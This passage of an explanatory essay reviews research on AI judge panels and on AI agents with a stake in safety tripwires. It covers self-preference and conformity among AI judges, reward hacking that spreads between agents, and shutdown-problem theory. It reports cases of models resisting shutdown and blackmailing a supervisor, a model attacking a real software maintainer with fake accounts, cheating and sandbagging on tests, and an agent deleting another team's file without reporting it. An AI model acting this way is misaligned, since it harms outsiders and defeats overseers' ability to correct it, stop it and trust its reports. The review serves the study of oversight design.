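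The effect was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 out of eight on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so the experiment cannot show which ranking was more accurate. The gap still matters for an adjudicator because it means the choice of judge changes the result.

AI judges also favour other models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models in 9,312 comparisons in which no judge rated its own output. Each family received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. Changing the make-up of a panel balanced across the families changed 18.5% of outcomes.

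Judges may favour models from their own family partly because the text is familiar. Text from their own family was about twice as predictable to them, token by token, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated favouritism by 61%. Awuni and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which found that judges favour models that behave like them, regardless of who made those models. However, in *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

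Part of the measured self-preference comes from uncertainty. A judge that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognize the right answer, and will sometimes choose its own wrong one by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often chose the substitute about as readily as their own. Across reruns of four earlier experiments, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, though a smaller bias remained.

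Uncertainty probably cannot explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. If it had ranked answers at random, it would have placed its own at 4.5 on average, barely better than the 4.7 they got from the other judges. Random ranking could explain more of the result for the Qwen models, because the other judges put their answers near the bottom.

None of these experiments tested whether a judge marks down its maker's competitors because they are competitors. In a ranking, though, a judge that moves models from its own family up also moves other companies' models down.

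### Judges who see one another's votes

Discussion can make a panel less accurate, though it could help if the judges with better arguments persuaded the rest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave about half of its AI judges a false belief about a scientific topic. All the judges read a debate between two copies of a stronger model, and panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 then discussed the question. When the panels had to reach a consensus, the share of correct decisions fell from 49% to 44%. Among panels that began with a correct majority, it fell from 93% to 82%.

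Even when the panels could end in disagreement, judges in the minority tended to give way, and they did so more often when they were right (26%) than when they were wrong (18%). In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Discussion may therefore help a varied panel, but it seems to harm one made of copies of one model. Human judges gained nothing from talking after the debate, while a simple vote on their separate answers was right 63% of the time. The AI judges were older models, so current ones may resist pressure better.

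*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) reports a more extreme effect in six fairly small open-weight models that classified content as safe or unsafe. When the judges voted without seeing other verdicts, the panel wrongly flagged 22% of harmless items. When every judge first saw six simulated colleagues call an item unsafe, the panel flagged every harmless item. Wrong claims that harmful content was safe had much less effect. Some commercial models mostly kept their own verdicts, while others usually switched to match the simulated colleagues. If a panel like this ruled on whether a tripwire had been crossed, it would be more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a real crossing.

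Conduct can spread between AI agents as well as opinions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions told agents to report such a problem and not to cheat. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, and what they saw there mattered enormously:

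| What the record contained | Agents who then cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had ruled on, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The AI reviewer approved only one cheat in 172, yet a third of the agents who saw the cheat still copied it. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they arrived early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet accepted the cheat, and 82% if it had. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

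An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Vaid separated these effects by showing agents the same cheat with different labels, and they were much more likely to copy it when it was labelled as accepted. Those agents were writing code, not judging, so applying the result to a panel of judges is an inference. But judges who consult earlier rulings also see a record of what the system accepted. They could copy one lenient ruling on a capability threshold in later cases, even after someone had corrected it.

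Judges who work together may also leave the checking to one another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents built a system to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but they could not do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's system than for the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about one point, and on a news-recommendation task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

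Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, and when they found a danger outside their own part, they more often ignored it or left it to someone else. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task, but the link was weaker for news recommendations.

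Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead who could change any part of the system. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 32 points, compared with the 24-point advantage of a single agent. The study tested only Claude models, and again none was an adjudicator. By analogy, five judges might each assume that another had checked whether the testers tried hard enough.

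### Remedies for an AI panel

An organiser can keep a developer's own models off any panel that rules on its products. But if the other judges are competitors' models, they have the opposite conflict of interest. Recusal also makes an 80% threshold harder to reach, because if one of five judges is removed, the remaining four must all agree. Open-weight models from makers with no stake in the case could take the empty seats. They tend to be weaker, but the results on the safety test suggest that adding a few weaker judges can improve a panel of mostly strong ones.

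*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that models from different companies may still make the same mistakes if they all receive the same instructions. The organiser could give some judges the raw test transcripts and others the developer's summary, but would then have to make sure that each had enough evidence to reach a decision.

Hiding who made the judged model takes little effort and removes one source of bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate selections of ready-made story elements, so that writing style could not reveal the author. Without labels, the judges did not favour their own selections once the analysis controlled for quality. Calling a selection "your own" raised its average score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale compared with calling it another model's,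 whether or not the label was true.

Hiding names leaves the style of ordinary text unchanged, and the judges in the medical study favoured their own answers almost equally with and without names. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the bias, but the bias returned when they removed differences in style more thoroughly. An organiser should therefore hide names and still keep related models off the panel.

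Each judge should commit to a ruling before it sees any other vote. This is the simplest protection against the pressure that Hu and Qu measured, and it rules out informal polls like those that swap committee members reportedly held before voting. If discussion follows, the organiser can record the votes before and after, and refer the case to a person if many judges switch. To prevent diffusion of responsibility, one named person or model should check that the evidence is complete and report the result without recommending a verdict.

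Cases with known answers show how accurate the judges are and how often they err together. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted examples to choose between voting rules. That is too few to measure shared errors precisely, because a judge that is right 92% of the time makes only about eight errors in 100 cases. The average overlap in errors can also mislead. When they altered the answer key so that judges with a common weakness were often wrong together, the panel's effective votes appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0, even though its majority rulings became less reliable.

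Questions with known answers are more useful for choosing judges than for designing a better voting rule. Kohli found that established methods of weighting votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the right answers. For many safety thresholds, nobody knows the right answers, so organisers would have to use past cases that later events settled.

Published reasons would make an AI panel's rulings easier to check, as they would for the swap committees. But they are weaker evidence of how an AI judge decided, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour, as Vaid notes. Organisers should publish the reasons after the vote, and clearly mark any ruling overturned on appeal before later judges read it. The audit note in Vaid's experiment only partly undid the damage, so removing the overturned ruling from the judges' file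 may be safer, although Vaid did not test this.

Human appeal has to cover unanimous rulings as well as split ones. In 1,000 cases under the last row of the voting table, the panel would refer 128 to a person and settle 872, 103 of them wrongly. If people also re-checked a random fifth of the settled cases, they would read another 174 and find about 21 of the mistakes. Most of the mistakes would remain, but the re-checks would show that the panel was wrong far more often than its agreement suggested. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) proposes a risk score that picks out doubtful rulings even where the judges agree, and using it to choose cases for re-checking could find more mistakes than random selection. A person could review every ruling that might halt a model or release a dangerous one.

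People may also read the rule differently from AI models. *Judge AI* (2026) gave language models a legal case that researchers had earlier put to US federal judges and law students. The models followed the letter of the law, as the students had, while the judges were more willing to depart from it when they thought the result was wrong. The main experiment used GPT-4o, an old model, but tests of many other models gave largely similar results. Literal reading suits a trigger such as a missed payment above $1 million. It suits the 2019 swap amendment less well, because the adjudicator has to consider purpose. It would also work less well when a developer has met the wording of a threshold but not its purpose.

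## AI agents with a stake in whether a tripwire fires

The model under test, unlike an AI judge ruling on someone else's case, is in a position closer to that of the borrower in a credit default swap. Its own conduct can set off the tripwire, and the ruling may lead to restrictions, retraining or shutdown. Theorists have studied this position since at least 2010, mostly through the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button, where pressing the button is the trigger and shutdown is the consequence.

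### An agent that prefers one outcome

Suppose an agent values being left running at 10 and being shut down at 4. If shutdown were otherwise certain, the agent would give up as much as 6 to prevent it, and an action that only halved the chance of shutdown would be worth 3. If the values were reversed, the agent would give up as much as 6 to get somebody to press the shutdown button. A fund makes a similar calculation when it decides whether to pay a borrower to default, but the agent both has the stake in the outcome and can take the action that triggers it.

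In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved that an agent that maximizes a numerical score can have an incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown, depending on the score its designers assign to shutdown. If that score is too low, the agent will give up other gains to keep people from pressing the shutdown button. If it is too high, the agent will give up other gains to get them to press it, and might do deliberate harm to persuade them.

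Elliott Thornley reached a similar result in *The Shutdown Problem* from general conditions on an agent's preferences. One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not whether it tampered with the button. Thornley also proved that more patient agents will give up more to tamper. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit a day and values each day's gain at 90% of the previous day's. It values running indefinitely at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. At 99%, it values running indefinitely at 100, and would give up as much as 96 to avoid a shutdown worth 4. This is awkward for developers, who want agents patient enough to work on long projects.

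### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed removing the stake by changing what the agent values. If the trigger fires, the formula subtracts the value the agent expected from that outcome and adds the value it expected from the other one. In the example, shutdown then counts as 4 − 4 + 10 = 10, which amounts to compensation of 6:

| Compensation for shutdown | Value of running | Value of shutdown | What the agent would give up |
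|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | Up to 6 to prevent shutdown |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | Nothing either way |
| 7 | 10 | 11 | Up to 1 to cause shutdown |

The compensation has to be exact, and the right amount changes, so someone has to keep recalculating it. If the agent's prospects improve until running is worth 12, compensation of 6 leaves it with 2 to gain by preventing shutdown. Armstrong expected an AI to be much better than people at sorting the possible futures for this calculation, but warned that delegating the job to it could be dangerous. The AI would be calculating its own compensation, like a borrower calculating its own payout.

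An indifferent agent is like a borrower that does equally well whether it defaults or pays its debts. The borrower has no reason of its own to default, but a small extra payment from a fund such as GSO would persuade it to.

Soares and colleagues found two deeper problems. The first concerns programs and machines that the agent builds. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would cost it 0.1. If the machines ignored the button, a shutdown would be a disaster, worth −100 instead of 4:

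| | Value of running | Value of shutdown | Compensation | Total if shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 9.9 | 4 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines ignore the button | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The compensation grows to cover the disaster, so the agent saves the 0.1 and builds machines that nobody can stop. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which indifference does work, including that the agent loses nothing by being cautious and that it and any agents it has created can still obey. The construction example fails both conditions, because caution would lose the agent 0.1 and the machines it builds can't be stopped.

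The second problem is that the agent can gain by arranging to be shut down whenever things go badly, just as a borrower compensated for default with a good year's profits would gain by defaulting in every bad year. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. If someone presses the shutdown button, the agent is compensated with the score it would expect when nobody presses. The agent could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, when the agent scores 10, so the compensation on tails would also be 10. Building the arm therefore raises the agent's expected score from 5 to 10.

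The timing of the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that calculates the compensation only once the agent has reached the situation where people could press the button. An agent compensated this way may still gain by avoiding that situation.

### Refusing to compare long and short lives

Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Whether it runs for one day or ten, it would rather do its job well than badly, but it has no preference between running for one day and running for ten.

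Having no preference between running and shutdown is different from being indifferent between them. An indifferent agent that values each at 10 will choose running as soon as it is worth 11, whereas an agent with no preference will still have none after one option improves a little. The equivalent borrower would be a company whose managers never weigh a plan that ends in default against one that doesn't, so a cheap loan conditional on default would not sway them.

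Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an attempt by Cullen and colleagues to train such agents in small grid games. The agents collect coins and can press a button that lets the game last longer. Cullen and colleagues score neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible game lengths:

Neutrality = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that the agent ends up with each length. With two lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and one that picks the longer game 90% of the time scores 0.47. The trained agents scored close to the maximum and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

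Thorstad objects that neutrality wastes opportunities. If the short game offers one coin and the long game 100, an ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 100. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 50.5. That loss may be acceptable for an agent that handles dangerous tasks. But the neutral agent hasn't learned to leave the button alone, because it still delays the end of these games half the time.

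Decision theorists also dispute whether such preferences are coherent. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) argues that some common kinds of incomplete preference conflict with widely accepted principles for choosing between gambles. The argument isn't aimed at Thornley. A designer might also accept an agent that breaks one of these principles if the agent reliably let people stop it.

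Thorstad doubts that the underlying problem is as hard as Thornley's theorem suggests, because the theorem leaves out what an agent learns from a request to stop. Suppose the request convinces the agent that continuing to run has a 10% chance of causing a disaster worth −100. Running is then worth (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −100) = −1, so the agent prefers shutting down, which is worth 4. This argument requires that the agent care about the disaster and trust the people who warn of it. It also helps less with an automatic tripwire, since the agent may learn nothing new from a test score about the harm it could do.

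### Agents that want to be shut down

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI agent the goal of being shut down. People would keep the off button out of its reach and shut it down in return for useful work. If the agent became able to escape their control, it would press the button itself, so the shutdown would act as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities.

An agent that gains from being shut down is like a borrower that profits from default, as Hovnanian would have done. The arrangement is safe if the borrower can default only in a harmless way, such as by missing a payment to its own subsidiary, but dangerous if it has to wreck its business first. If the agent cannot reach the shutdown button itself, sabotage may get it shut down sooner than work would. If both lead to shutdown, but work lowers its utility by 3 and sabotage lowers it by only 1, the agent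 will choose sabotage.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that this objection, which comes from Soares and colleagues, is not so serious. One possible defence is that any agent whose goal depends on what people do has some reason to manipulate them, but for most other goals, alarming people is not the direct way to succeed. People could refuse to shut down an agent that misbehaves, but then they couldn't use the off button when they most needed it.

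### Shutdown tests and the July 2026 attack

These theories describe agents with stable values, which current models may not have. The evidence that models resist shutdown is mixed, as Thorstad's review of tests on older models illustrates. In its 2025 safety report (system card) for Claude 4, Anthropic described a test in which fictional emails revealed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

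Schlatter and colleagues told 13 models, partway through a series of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions asked the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. Telling the models that a more capable system would replace them also worked, which is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive.

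The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more recent evidence of models ignoring limits to finish a task. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. The model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

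Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the episode in a simulation for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that an attack would do real harm, but it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

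They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. The right-hand column gives the share of runs in which a model stated in its reasoning that someone had fabricated the results it was getting from its software tools:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
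| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

A low rate in this table does not always mean restraint. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held back, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas the newer Claude models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task.

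### What recognising a test does to a threshold

If a model recognises that it is being tested, the test can overstate or understate the danger it poses. The model may attack more readily than it would in real use if it concludes that its targets are imaginary, or behave better than usual if it suspects that somebody is checking its conduct.

Mythos 5 considered the second possibility in only 2% of runs. Later Claude models considered it far more often and attacked far less, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

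A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a tripwire fires if a model attacks outsiders in more than 10% of test runs. The model attacks in 20% of runs that it takes to be real and never in runs that it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share r of the runs, then:

Measured rate = (1 − r) × 20%

At r = 2%, the measured rate is 19.6% and the tripwire fires. At r = 60%, the measured rate is 8% and the tripwire does not fire, although the model would behave no better in real use. The developer, which usually gains when the tripwire does not fire, could report a large improvement in safety.

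Nobody can measure r directly. System cards typically report how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). That figure is a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing signs of test recognition inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes made the model more likely to misbehave. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews other work with similar results, but also a study of open-weight models in which mentioning the test had little effect on their answers.

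Most of this research concerns how models behave. On a capability test, a model that recognised the test's purpose might deliberately underperform and so keep its score below the threshold.

Cheating, by contrast, can raise a capability score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a set of hacking problems. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the problems but solved only 26.1% without cheats such as looking up published answers. A tripwire set at a 40% pass rate would have fired for the average model, which had not shown that level of skill. Instructions that forbade cheating and set explicit penalties cut cheating from 33.0% of attempts to 8.5%.

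### How far models differ

The security startup Gray Swan measured cheating on ordinary tasks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The table combines the tracker's figures with others that the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported from it:

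| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Frequent cheating is therefore avoidable in capable agents. An adjudicator also can't assume that a test that works for one model will work for another. The low rates are encouraging, but they could partly reflect models recognizing that they are being tested, and a model that rarely cheats on office tasks may act differently when the result affects its own future.

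### Habit, test artefact or goal

Training rewards finished tasks, so it may simply have taught models to finish them. Järviniemi and colleagues lean towards this explanation for Mythos 5. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. A habit of finishing tasks would explain why the model gave a sensible answer when asked about harm and then attacked anyway. It also fits the shutdown tests, where a clear instruction usually overcame the resistance.

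The behaviour could instead be an artefact of unrealistic tests, in which the people a model attacks are imaginary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) lends this some support. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found four serious incidents, all in hacking exercises built by one partner. The instructions for those exercises described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to real systems. A model that acts badly because it believes it is in a test can therefore do real damage if it is wrong.

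The interpretation closest to the theory is that the models are goal-directed, protecting their own future or some other aim across situations. The Claude 4 blackmail test looks most like this, but it proves little because it was a single invented scenario that gave the model obvious leverage. Neither AISI's scenarios nor Gray Swan's measured whether a model would change its results to stop a tripwire from firing. A learned habit of finishing tasks best explains most of this evidence, but that is only partly reassuring, because a habit of getting past obstacles could extend to tripwires, and more training might turn it into something closer to a goal.

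### Evidence and consequences outside the agent's control

Under all three explanations, an adjudicator should rely as far as possible on evidence that the agent does not produce. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI discovered the July incident because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, not because a model reported it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated in a separate set of hacking tests that month, and that most would not admit it when asked. If the agent can't edit them, network records and copies of changed files are useful whether a model hides its conduct from habit, from a mistaken belief about the test, or on purpose.

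The developer should also avoid giving the agent anything to gain from the ruling. In particular, it should not use the tripwire's result as a reward or penalty in training. Rewarding a model for staying below a threshold could make doing so a habit, and would give a goal-directed model a reason to do it. If the problem is only an unrealistic test, leaving out the reward does little harm. A milder consequence also reduces the agent's stake, since an agent that wants to finish its work loses less from closer monitoring than from shutdown. Neither measure requires anyone to calculate exact compensation.

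Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that recognised the test deserves less weight because, under all three explanations, the same model could act differently elsewhere.

Capability tests are harder to protect, because the evidence of a model's skill at planning an attack comes mainly from its own work. Other testers can repeat the test and compare the score with what the model does in ordinary use. If the results still conflict, the adjudicator can presume that the model has crossed the threshold, but this would give an agent that wanted the tripwire to fire a reason to make its results unclear.
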